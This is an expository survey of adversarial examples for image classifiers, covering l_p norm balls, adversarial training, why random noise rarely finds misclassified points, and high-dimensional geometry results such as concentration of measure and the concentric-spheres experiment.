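# Small l_p-norm adversarial perturbations and the difficulty of finding them during training

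## Adversarial examples, norm balls and why training must search

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The best classifiers are neural networks, and they make few mistakes on photographs like the ones they trained on. They do much worse on photographs with small, carefully chosen changes. An adversarial example is an altered input that the classifier gets wrong, even though it lies within a stated small distance of an input the classifier gets right and has the same true label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes that the original and the altered copy can look identical to the human eye.

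Few slightly altered copies of a photograph fool the classifier, so training on randomly altered copies will hardly ever include one that does. Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence, therefore uses optimisation to search for such copies, and repeats the search throughout training.

### The loss and its gradient

Let x be a picture, stored as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, y its correct label, and θ the network's weights, which training adjusts. The network computes a probability for every label, and the classifier returns the most probable one. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on x. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of about 0.01, and a probability of 0.10 gives about 2.3. The predicted label changes abruptly, but the loss changes gradually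 as the pixels change, so a rising loss can show that a picture is getting closer to an error before the error happens.

Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a small step against it. The same computation also yields the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise as each pixel value increased. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) does it in many.

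### Norms and norm balls

Whether an image is "slightly altered" depends on the size of the perturbation δ, the list of changes to its pixel values. Researchers measure that size with an l_p norm, and four of these norms matter here. For example, changing the pixels of a four-pixel greyscale picture by 2, −4, 0 and 4 grey levels out of 255 gives δ = (2, −4, 0, 4).

| Norm | What it measures | For δ = (2, −4, 0, 4) |
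|---|---|---|
| l_0 | number of changed pixels | 3 |
| l_1 | sum of the absolute changes | 2 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 10 |
| l_2 | Euclidean length | √(4 + 16 + 0 + 16) = 6 |
| l_infinity | largest single change | 4 |

Although l_0 is commonly called a norm, it strictly isn't one, because doubling every change does not change its value. On the 0-to-1 scale, the last three values are 10/255, 6/255 and 4/255.

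A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a distance ε of a given picture, under a chosen norm. The l_2 ball is round, while the l_infinity ball is a box because each pixel value can move up or down by as much as ε independently of the others.

The standard test case uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. The usual radius is ε = 8/255 in l_infinity, which Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, call the most common choice for CIFAR. Of the 186 robust models that Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took from the public leaderboard RobustBench, 98 belong to this setting. A change of eight levels is small for a single pixel, but the l_infinity box allows it in all 3,072 values at once, so the corners of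 the box lie at an l_2 distance of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, from the original image. RobustBench's separate l_2 setting for the same images has a radius of only 0.5.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still gets right after a named attack has searched the ball around each one. The standard choice is AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that researchers run without tuning. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the measured figure is an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, since a stronger attack might find errors that AutoAttack missed. They report that a standard network without adversarial training has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 0% robust accuracy at 8/255. The most robust model in Bunzel's collection, whose newest entries date from 2024, reaches 75.28%.

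### Why the balls are small, and what they fail to measure

An adversarial example must keep its true label, but no program can check this condition. Checking it directly would require a person to judge every altered picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that the norm ball avoids this difficulty. If the radius ε is so small that no change within the ball can alter what the picture shows, then any model prediction in the ball that differs from the original label can be counted as an error without human review.

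*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that a classifier has no good reason to answer differently for two inputs that differ by less than 1/255 of the range in every value, because an image file with 8 bits per value discards anything finer. This argument doesn't cover the standard radius, which is eight times larger. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) observes that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half the range can turn any photograph into a uniform grey image. Somewhere between these limits, it stops being safe to assume that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged, and only people looking at the images can determine where.

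The l_p distance between two images is a poor measure of how different they look to people. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) showed that images can look much the same despite a large l_p distance. Slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 image barely changes its appearance, yet in their two examples the l_2 distance was at least 15.83, about nine times the maximum possible under an l_infinity bound of 8/255. They also showed that a small distance doesn't guarantee similar appearance. When they altered images within an l_infinity distance of 0.1 to mislead both people and the network, online participants chose the right label 36% of the time, against 91% for unaltered images. That distance is more than three times the standard bound of 8/255, however, so the result doesn't show whether images altered within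 the standard bound can also mislead people.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tested whether images keep their original labels under perturbations of up to 8/255. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, including those it got wrong before the attack. Three people and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked images. The team classed 727 as invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four raters chose the original label and no human chose it with high confidence. Some of these had become unreadable, and others looked enough like the wrong class to fool people. Three human raters is very few, and all three belonged to the research team. The images also came from an attack on an unusually robust network, and earlier work cited by the team found that such attacks are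 more likely to fool people. For an ordinary network, the label assumption at 8/255 is probably sound for nearly every image. Near the top of the leaderboard, however, some of the errors the benchmark counts against a network are ones people would also make.

Robustness can be harmful when the norm ball is too large. Tramèr and colleagues took a classifier of handwritten digits that came with certificates, which are proofs that no change within a given ball alters its answer. The certificates covered 87% of the test images at an l_infinity radius of 0.4. The researchers edited digits by hand, within that radius, until people read them as different digits, and the classifier agreed with the people in 12% of cases. The proofs were correct, but the ball included images that people label differently. The researchers also proved that building a distance measure that always agrees with human labels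 is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because anyone with the measure could label a new image by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

### Adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training picks the weights that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Adversarial training replaces the loss at each image with the highest loss anywhere in the ball around it. Mądry and colleagues write the aim in a form that goes back to Abraham Wald's statistics of the 1930s and 1940s:

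$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here E is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation, in the brackets, holds the weights fixed and searches one ball for the worst point. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make these worst points less bad on average.

A low enough cross-entropy loss guarantees that the network classifies an input correctly. If the network gives the correct label a probability above one half, no other label can have a higher probability, and a probability of one half corresponds to a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. So if the maximum loss in a ball is below 0.69, the ball contains no adversarial example. This guarantee requires the true maximum. A search that stops at a lower point underestimates the maximum, and the outer minimisation then minimises this underestimate.

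### The argument for searching

The case for putting a search inside training has six steps.

1. Nearly every image has an adversarial example close by.
2. Adversarial examples fill a tiny share of the norm ball.
3. Random sampling therefore misses them.
4. Training corrects only those errors that turn up among its training points.
5. So training must search for adversarial examples by optimisation.
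6. That search can miss, and the network changes in response to it.

The opening claim has firm support for standard networks. A robust accuracy of 0% leaves little room for doubt, because each successful attack produces an actual adversarial example. Such examples can exist near most images and still be rare among the possible perturbations. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) finds that, for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, most images are open to small attacks, while random perturbations ten times larger mostly leave the network's answer unchanged.

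Random noise has little effect on the loss because the effects of its individual changes mostly cancel. If the loss is roughly linear near the image, moving each of the 3,072 values by ε in the direction that raises the loss produces 3,072 small increases that add up. When the signs are random, about half of the changes lower the loss instead, and the total averages zero. If the gradient entries are similar in size, the coordinated perturbation changes the loss about √3072, or 55, times as much as a typical random one of the same l_infinity size.

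Goodfellow and colleagues tested what this means for training, using handwritten digits. Without adversarial training, their network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM's adversarial examples. Training with two versions of random noise instead gave error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, so the noise provided essentially no protection. Training on FGSM examples reduced the rate to 17.9%, though this makes the method look better than it is, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training. The failure of the noise is the more useful finding, and it supports steps 3 and 4 together.

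Step 4 is too strong if read literally. The network uses the same weights for every point in a ball, so correcting its answer at one point also changes its answers nearby. Adversarial training could not work without this effect, because each visit to an image usually supplies only one bad point from the ball. The weaker, defensible claim is that nothing in the objective pushes the network to be right in a region that never affects the loss. This also limits step 5, because a training method can compute an upper bound on the loss over the whole ball and reduce that bound without ever finding an adversarial example. The "must" in step 5 therefore applies only to training that learns from individual points, which includes the usual form of adversarial training.

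Mądry and colleagues found that PGD reached similar loss values from many starting points, but they concede that isolated maxima with much higher loss may still exist. Each weight update also changes which points in the ball have high loss, so earlier adversarial examples become outdated and the search has to be repeated.

### Rare, isolated and hard to find

Calling an adversarial example a needle in a haystack conflates being rare, being isolated and being hard to find, which don't always occur together. An adversarial example is rare if the points that the classifier gets wrong fill a small share of the norm ball's volume. It is isolated if it belongs to a small pocket surrounded by correctly classified points. How hard it is to find depends on the search method, so calling it hard to find means little without specifying the method.

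Adversarial examples can be rare within a norm ball and still very easy to find. Suppose the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier's answer changes, is a flat plane that cuts a cap off an l_2 ball, one tenth of the way from the centre to the edge. In three dimensions the cap would hold over 40% of the ball's volume, but in 3,072 dimensions it holds less than a millionth, so random sampling would almost never find it. However, the cap is a single connected region that reaches the edge of the ball, and if the loss rises towards the plane, one step along the gradient lands inside it.

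Random sampling can also find errors that a gradient search misses. If a classifier gets 1% of a ball wrong but its loss is perfectly flat around the original image, the gradient there is zero and gives a search no direction to follow. A few hundred random samples would still almost certainly include an error.

High dimension makes the cap very thin, but it does not seem to make the search harder in practice. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) compares the same image collections at different resolutions and finds that adversarial examples consistently become easier to craft as the number of input values grows. On one collection, the mean squared change that an attack needed to cause any wrong answer fell about fifteenfold between resolutions 64 and 400. The loss of an ordinary network usually slopes towards the error, which gives the search a direction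 to follow.

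## How small a share of the ball is misclassified

Szegedy and colleagues, who named adversarial examples, also gave the first evidence that they are rare. They trained small classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and measured each perturbation as the root-mean-square change per pixel, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Their optimiser found a misclassified copy of every training image. For the two networks with two hidden layers, the perturbations averaged 0.058 and 0.065. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, though larger, caused no errors on the same images. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 caused errors on 5.0% and 4.3% of them.

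The linear classifiers in that experiment had higher error rates, misclassifying 5.0% to 18.3% of the images under noise of 0.1. But they misclassified 6.7% to 21.2% without noise, so the noise did essentially no harm.

A second experiment compared noise with adversarial perturbations of about the same size on test images. Three networks had test errors of 2.0% to 2.1%. Noise of 0.06 raised these to between 2.2% and 2.6%, while adversarial perturbations averaging 0.058 to 0.062 raised them to 100%.

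Szegedy and colleagues described the errors as low-probability "pockets" that are hard to find efficiently by random sampling around an image. They guessed that the pockets lie near every image, much as rational numbers lie near every real number. The noise results support the low probability but not the pocket shape, because a flat boundary with everything beyond it misclassified would produce the same results.

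### A flat boundary in high dimension

Suppose the decision boundary is a plane at l_2 distance r from the image, and the noise is uniform in an l_2 ball of radius R > r. The misclassified part of the ball is the cap beyond the plane. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues bound the cap's volume by fitting the cap inside a half-ball of smaller radius.

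Let p be the point of the plane nearest to the image. Any point in the cap lies some distance s beyond the plane and some distance u to the side of p. It also lies within R of the image, so (r + s)² + u² ≤ R². Expanding the square and dropping the positive term 2rs leaves s² + u² ≤ R² − r². The left side is the squared distance from p, so the whole cap fits in a half-ball of radius √(R² − r²) around p. Volume in n dimensions grows as the n-th power of the radius, which gives

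$$P(\text{noise crosses the boundary}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{r^2}{R^2}\right)^{n/2}$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072. If the noise is twice as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation (R = 2r), the bracket is 0.75 and the exponent is 1,536, so the chance is at most about 10⁻¹⁹². At R = 5r the bound is 3 × 10⁻²⁸, and at R = 10r it is 10⁻⁷.

These numbers are easier to understand in standard deviations. Nearly all of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface, so nearly every noise sample has length close to R. That length is spread over n independent directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary. Along that direction, the noise moves the image towards or away from the boundary with a standard deviation of about R/√n. The boundary is therefore about r√n/R standard deviations away, which is 28 at R = 2r and 5.5 at R = 10r. Sutton and colleagues point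 out that Gaussian noise and noise from a cube behave similarly, because their lengths also hardly vary in high dimension.

### The same calculation for the l_infinity box

In the l_infinity box, coordinated changes add up, while random ones mostly cancel. For a linear model with weights w, a perturbation δ shifts the score by w·δ. The worst-case shift is ε‖w‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

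Noise drawn uniformly from the box moves each value by a random amount between −ε and ε, with variance ε²/3. The total shift has mean zero and, because the variances add across the values, standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3. The worst case is therefore √3·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ standard deviations from the mean. If the weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is close to √(2n/π), or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image, which puts the worst case about 77 standard deviations away.

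An attack seldom needs the full worst-case shift. If a tenth of it is enough to cross the boundary, the boundary is 7.7 standard deviations away. The probability that this noise produces a shift of at least z standard deviations is at most e^(−z²/2), here about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so noise almost never crosses the boundary even when the attack can shift ten times as far as it needs to.

This result requires the weights to be spread over many pixels. If the model depended on a single pixel, ‖w‖₁ and ‖w‖₂ would be equal and the worst case would be only 1.7 standard deviations out, which noise could easily reach in any dimension. Trained networks seem to be much closer to the spread-out case. In one example from Sutton and colleagues, an attack moved a picture of a cat along the loss gradient with an l_1 length of 67.98 and an l_2 length of 1.94. The ratio is 35, compared with 44 for Gaussian weights,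 so if the network is roughly linear near this image, the worst case lies about 61 standard deviations out.

### Two thousand noisy copies of each image

Sutton and colleagues tested the prediction on trained networks. For each of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they trained a small convolutional network to tell the two classes apart. They perturbed each correctly classified image along the loss gradient at 256 evenly spaced lengths between 0 and 5, and defined r as the shortest length that changed the network's answer. For every image where this attack worked, they drew 2,000 perturbations uniformly from an l_2 ball and scaled them to ball radii R = r, 2r, 5r and 10r. They counted an image as flipped if any of the 2,000 changed the answer.

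They repeated the experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and GTSRB, a set of pictures of German road signs. For ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, they used two networks that others had trained and 20,480 validation images. The last three columns below give the share of successfully attacked images that flipped.

| Images | Input values | Attack works | Flipped, R = 2r | Flipped, R = 5r | Flipped, R = 10r |
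|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| GTSRB | 2,700 | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 97.07% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |

These percentages give the share of images for which at least one of 2,000 noisy copies fooled the network, not the odds that a single copy does. At R = 10r, the cat picture and a picture of an aeroplane would both count as flipped, though 83 of the cat's 2,000 noisy copies fooled its network and only 4 of the aeroplane's did.

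The first three rows are also medians over pairs of classes numbered consecutively in the dataset, which for CIFAR-10 means nine of the 45 pairs. At R = 2r the median pair is deer against dog, where 0.17% is three of nearly 1,800 images. Over all 45 pairs the median at R = 10r is 29%, and pairs range from 4.7% for deer against horse to 58.8% for dog against truck. So 40.57% is at the high end of the typical misclassification rates under noise.

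Noise at R = 10r is also far larger than anything in the standard norm ball. Uniform noise in the l_infinity box of radius 8/255 has an l_2 length of about ε√(n/3), which for CIFAR-10 is 32 × 8/255, or 1.0. The average r on these networks was between about 0.35 and 1.5, depending on the pair. Noise from the standard box therefore has a length between roughly 0.7r and 3r, a range in which Sutton and colleagues found almost no flips. For the cat, noise at R = 10r had a length of 19.4, which typically changes every colour value by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. A person could still recognise the cat, but the image would be very noisy.

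### Why noise flips more images than the bound allows

The experiment confirms that noise is a very poor attack, but the noise flipped far more images than the flat-boundary formula predicts. At R = 10r the formula's bound is 10⁻⁷ per sample, so 2,000 samples should flip at most one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000, but they flipped two in five. At R = 5r they should have flipped essentially none, but they flipped 2.57%. The results of Szegedy and colleagues also exceed the prediction. Their average perturbation of 0.058 corresponds to an l_2 distance of 1.6, which is more than five standard deviations for noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. A flat boundary at that distance would give an error rate of about 3 in 100 million, but they measured 5.0%.

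Part of the answer is that r is too large. Sutton and colleagues searched along one straight line per image, so their r is an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary. It is certainly an overestimate for some images, because noise at R = r flipped a few, up to 0.26% of the test images for one pair. A ball whose radius is the true distance can contain no errors, whatever the shape of the boundary.

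The attack's failures also suggest that its direction was often poor. At the median pair, it found no error for 10% of the test images, even with a length of up to 5. Stronger attacks on an ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 network find an error for every image within the standard box, whose corners are only 1.74 from the image. This comparison is rough because networks that choose between two labels are probably harder to fool than networks that choose between ten.

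The formula is very sensitive to errors in r. If the true distance is half the recorded one, noise at R = 10r is twenty times the true distance, and the boundary is 2.8 standard deviations out instead of 5.5. About one sample in 360 then crosses it, so 2,000 samples almost always include one that does, and the prediction changes from almost no flipped images to almost all of them.

With 2,000 samples, the chance of finding an error is even when the boundary is about 3.4 standard deviations away. For a flat boundary on CIFAR-10, this happens when the recorded r is 1.6 times the true distance at R = 10r, 3.3 times at R = 5r and 8 times at R = 2r. Going by the measured shares, the attack would then have overstated the distance by at least these factors on about 41%, 2.6% and 0.17% of the images, respectively, which seems a believable spread for a one-line search.

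ImageNet fits less well, because with 150,528 input values the recorded r would have to be 11 times too large for 1% to 3% of the images. Rounding could explain some of this. The shortest length the attack tried was about 0.02, so an image almost exactly on the boundary would still get an r of 0.02.

### From noise errors back to a distance

The same relation can run in reverse and turn an error rate under noise into an estimate of the distance to the nearest error. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) made this the centre of *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ causes errors at a rate μ, and the boundary is flat, then the distance to it is

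$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A network that errs on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1 has a flat boundary 0.23 away from the image. The noise itself has a typical length of 5.5 on CIFAR-10, about 24 times as much. So a network can seem quite tolerant of noise and still have an error very close by. Ford and colleagues argued that errors under noise and adversarial examples are two sides of one phenomenon, and that small adversarial distances are what one should expect from a network that still makes some errors under noise.

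For the two example pictures, the relation gives shorter distances to the boundary than the attack did. The cat's 83 errors in 2,000 imply a distance of 0.61, but the attack needed 1.94. The aeroplane's 4 errors imply 0.20, but the attack needed 0.39. A stronger attack on both pictures would directly test why the distances differ. If it found errors near 0.61 and 0.20, the gap would be due to the one-line search. If it found none that close, the boundary could not be flat.

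### Random directions and curved boundaries

*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studied how flat decision boundaries are and how far one must move from an image in a random direction before the label changes. For a flat boundary the distance is about √n times r, since a random direction of length 1 has a component of only about 1/√n towards the boundary. For CIFAR-10 this is roughly 55r. The paper also considered an attacker who searches for the smallest perturbation that combines m random directions. The distance is then about √(n/m) times r. If m is 1% of n, the attacker needs only about 10r.

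The relation holds for a curved boundary as long as the curvature is small enough. To measure curvature, Fawzi and colleagues find, for each point on the boundary, the largest ball that touches that point and stays entirely on one side. The smallest radius of these balls, on either side, is q, and the curvature is 1/q. Their theorem for a single random direction requires q to be at least 5n times r, and a further constant makes the requirement stricter. For CIFAR-10, q must be more than 15,000 times r.

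The condition is severe because random noise moves a point so far sideways. Over a sideways distance of √n·r, a sphere of radius q bends away from its tangent plane by about n·r²/(2q). This is smaller than r only when q is more than n·r/2, or about 1,500r for CIFAR-10. A boundary that looks flat over the length of an adversarial perturbation can therefore still bend a great deal over the length of the noise.

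Even slight curvature could also explain the excess flips in principle. At R = 10r, a boundary that curved towards the image in all directions, with a radius of about 130r, would come close enough for 2,000 samples to have an even chance of crossing it.

Evidence from Fawzi and colleagues suggests that the boundaries are flatter than that. They compared measured distances to the boundary with √(n/m)·r on 1,000 images for each of four networks, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. When the subspace dimension m was a hundredth of n, the measured distances were on average only 4% to 10% longer than predicted. They also plotted slices of the boundary through random directions, which looked almost straight except where three classes met. In one of the three settings they plotted, their curvature estimate implies a radius of at least 5,000r. But these were different networks, and the smallest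 subspaces tested had a hundredth of the input dimensions (about 30 on CIFAR-10). They tested the relation only for a partly random search. For a single random direction they relied on the theorem, whose constants are loose in that case.

Large noise may also fool a network because the pictures no longer resemble its training data. The colour values in the noisy cat image fell well outside the 0 to 1 range, and Sutton and colleagues clipped them for display but not for classification. A network might give all such pictures the same default label, which would misclassify images of the other class no matter how far they were from the nearest boundary.

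If that were the main cause, however, most noisy copies of a flipped image should be misclassified, but only 4% of the cat's were. Szegedy and colleagues also reported 51% accuracy on digits under noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits barely readable. Giving every digit the same default label would have produced about 10% accuracy. Neither result rules out the effect on other images.

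Of the three explanations, only the overstated r has been directly proven, at least for some images. On CIFAR-10, a modest error in r would be enough to account for the 40.57%, but whether it accounts for all of the excess is still open. Noise is still an ineffective way to search the standard ball, because even the measured flip rate there is close to zero.

### When random noise does find the errors

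High dimension alone does not make errors rare. Sutton and colleagues constructed a case where noise keeps causing errors however large the dimension n becomes. The two classes are the halves of a ball of radius 1, and the classifier labels every data point correctly by its half. In high dimension, most of each half-ball lies close to the flat face where the halves meet, so a typical data point is only about 1/√n from the boundary.

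Noise of a fixed length R moves a point towards the boundary by about R/√n. The point's distance to the boundary shrinks at the same rate, so the boundary stays the same number of standard deviations away. As n grows, the chance that noise changes the label approaches arctan(R)/π, which is one in four for R = 1. Sutton and colleagues prove that the limit is above zero, and in simulations with 10,000 data points and 10,000 perturbations, the rate of label changes stayed roughly constant as n grew.

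If the two halves are separated by any fixed gap, the number of standard deviations grows with √n and the chance of an error falls exponentially. Sutton and colleagues conclude that random sampling misses adversarial examples because of the margin between the data and the boundary. A margin that is small compared with R is enough, provided it is large compared with R/√n.

This also suggests why errors tend to be rare in the classifiers people use. Without such a margin, a classifier would fail on ordinary grainy photographs, and its developers would notice. Even a thin margin is enough for it to pass every test with random noise, though an error remains within reach of an attack.

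### Measuring shares too small to count

Counting errors among random samples cannot measure a very small misclassified share. If 2,000 samples contain no errors, we can say with 95% confidence only that errors fill less than 0.15% of the ball. The true share might be 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻¹⁰⁰. On CIFAR-10, this method therefore gives no useful estimate for most of the attackable images, even at R = 10r.

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) use the term adversarial volume for the volume of all points in the ball that the classifier gets wrong although a person would keep the original label. They use it to compare defences and show that the same volume can be harmless or harmful depending on its shape. Random noise added before classification easily moves an attack out of a thin filament, but much less easily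 out of a compact round region. A filament can also reach very close to the image while filling almost none of the ball, so a small share is by itself little indication of how close the nearest error is.

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2019) estimates the share of the ball that is misclassified by adapting multi-level splitting, a method for estimating the probability of rare events. The method breaks a nearly impossible event into a chain of fairly likely ones. It needs a measure of how close a point is to being misclassified. A natural choice is the network's highest score for a wrong label minus its score for the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network's answer is wrong.

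The procedure starts with, say, 1,000 random points in the ball and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. It copies these until there are 1,000 again and moves each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes a copy's score below the lowest of the 100 kept. The copies spread out over the part of the ball where scores are at least this high, and the next round again keeps the top tenth. If misclassified points first make up a tenth of the sample after 19 rounds, they fill about 10⁻²⁰ of the ball. With 100 random moves per point in each round, this takes about two million evaluations of the network, while plain sampling would need around 10²⁰ to find a single misclassified point.

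Webb and colleagues reported that their method's results matched those of formal verification on benchmark problems, and that it also ran on networks too large for the verifiers. In *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021) used a related splitting method to test statistically whether the misclassified share of the ball is below a chosen level.

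Splitting works when the score rises gradually on the way to an error, which is also what a gradient attack needs. If a small misclassified region lies where the score is flat, no intermediate level leads to it, and the estimate can be far too low. Any error the procedure finds is real, and anyone can check it. If it finds none, the result is still a statistical estimate and does not prove that the ball is free of errors.

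## Why nearly every image has a misclassified point nearby, and what shape the regions take

Attacks find a misclassified point inside the standard ball around nearly every image, even though random noise within that ball almost never produces an error. This is possible because, in thousands of dimensions, a set can have far too little volume for random sampling to hit and still lie close to almost every point.

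### Concentration of measure

On the surface of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n in size, or 0.018 when n is 3,072. If one coordinate is the north–south direction, nearly every point lies close to the equator, and only about 3 in 100 million lie more than 0.1 north or south of it.

If we extend the southern half of the sphere to include every point within 0.1 of it, the enlarged set covers all but about 1.5 in 100 million of the points. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, any other set that covers at least half of the surface, however ragged its outline, will cover at least as much as the enlarged half-sphere when extended by the same distance.

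Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, used this inequality to limit the robustness of every possible classifier. In their setting, each class of data has some density over the sphere, and the classifier gives every point of the sphere a label. Choose a class c whose label covers at most half of the sphere (with two or more classes, there is always one). Let V_c be the highest density of that class, relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. A random data point from the class is then either already misclassified or within a distance ε of a point with another label, with probability at least

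$$1 - V_c\,\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\;e^{-(n-1)\,\varepsilon^2/2}$$

where ε is the distance along the surface. The proof is short. The points with labels other than c cover at least half of the sphere, so extending that set by ε covers nearly everything. Only data in the small remainder are safe, and the class can place at most V_c times the remainder's share of the sphere there.

For n = 3,072, ε = 0.1 and an evenly spread class (V_c = 1), the subtracted term is 1.3 × 10⁻⁷, so at most about one data point in 7 million is safe. A distance of 0.1 is short, since two random points on this sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Even if the class is a thousand times denser at its peak, the theorem still covers 99.99% of its points.

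The guarantee disappears once V_c exceeds about 7 million. A class that occupies everything more than 0.1 north of the equator has a V_c of more than 60 million, so the guarantee does not apply to it. A classifier with its boundary on the equator keeps every point of that class at least 0.1 away from an error.

Real images lie in a box, because each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. For the box, Shafahi and colleagues proved that the corresponding probability in the l_2 norm is at least

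$$1 - U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

where U_c is the highest density of the class within the box, again relative to an even spread. For an evenly spread class and ε = 1, this gives 99.97% in any dimension. Opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 box are 55 apart. A similar theorem covers l_0 perturbations. If U_c is 1, changing 200 of the 3,072 values is enough for all but about 4 points in a million.

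The result is much weaker for the l_infinity norm. At the standard radius of 8/255, the subtracted term is about 5 even for an evenly spread class, so the formula gives no guarantee. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets in the box expand almost this slowly under the l_infinity norm, so a better proof would not help much.

### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested the geometric explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using a problem where the correct answer is always known. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The team trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points, and it made no errors on a further 20 million.

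They then ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps from random starting points, returning to the same sphere after each step so that the true label could not change. The search found errors at an average l_2 distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. PGD does not always find the nearest error, so the true average may be smaller. Below 100 dimensions the attack found no errors, and at 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7.

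Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any model. Among all error sets that fill a share μ of the inner sphere, the one farthest from a typical point is a cap, and its average distance is about

$$d \approx \frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Ford and colleagues used the same relation for noise. Here σ = 1/√n, because each coordinate of a random point on the sphere varies by about that much. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% means the nearest error is at most 0.10 away. Doubling that distance requires reducing the error rate to about 2 in a million. The team trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its nearest errors were close to the largest distance that error rate allows.

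One of the designs makes the cause of the errors easy to see. It has a single hidden layer that squares its inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. After a suitable rotation of the axes, the network places a point z on the inner sphere when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{500} \alpha_i z_i^2 < 1$$

The classifier is perfect if every coefficient α_i lies between 1/1.3², or 0.59, and 1. When the network was trained on unlimited data, it reached such a solution and had no adversarial examples. When it was trained on a million points, well over half of the coefficients were outside this range, although its estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A typical point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors from coefficients that are too high and too low average out. An attacker moves the point towards the axes where the coefficients are too high, so the errors no longer average out and the point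 can be misclassified.

Ordinary training did not preserve a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues started this network from coefficients that were all correct and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps adversarial examples had appeared. Training lowered the average loss by making the network more confident on typical points, and the rare directions where the boundary was moving the wrong way had almost no effect on that average.

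### Directions that lead off the data

The errors in the sphere experiment lay on the data surface itself. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, describe how errors can also lie close to a surface that a network classifies perfectly. They assume that the images of each class form a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. The difference in dimension is called the codimension. To be robust at radius ε, a classifier must be correct throughout a tube of that radius around the surface. The tube extends in every direction of the input space, but the training data cover only the surface.

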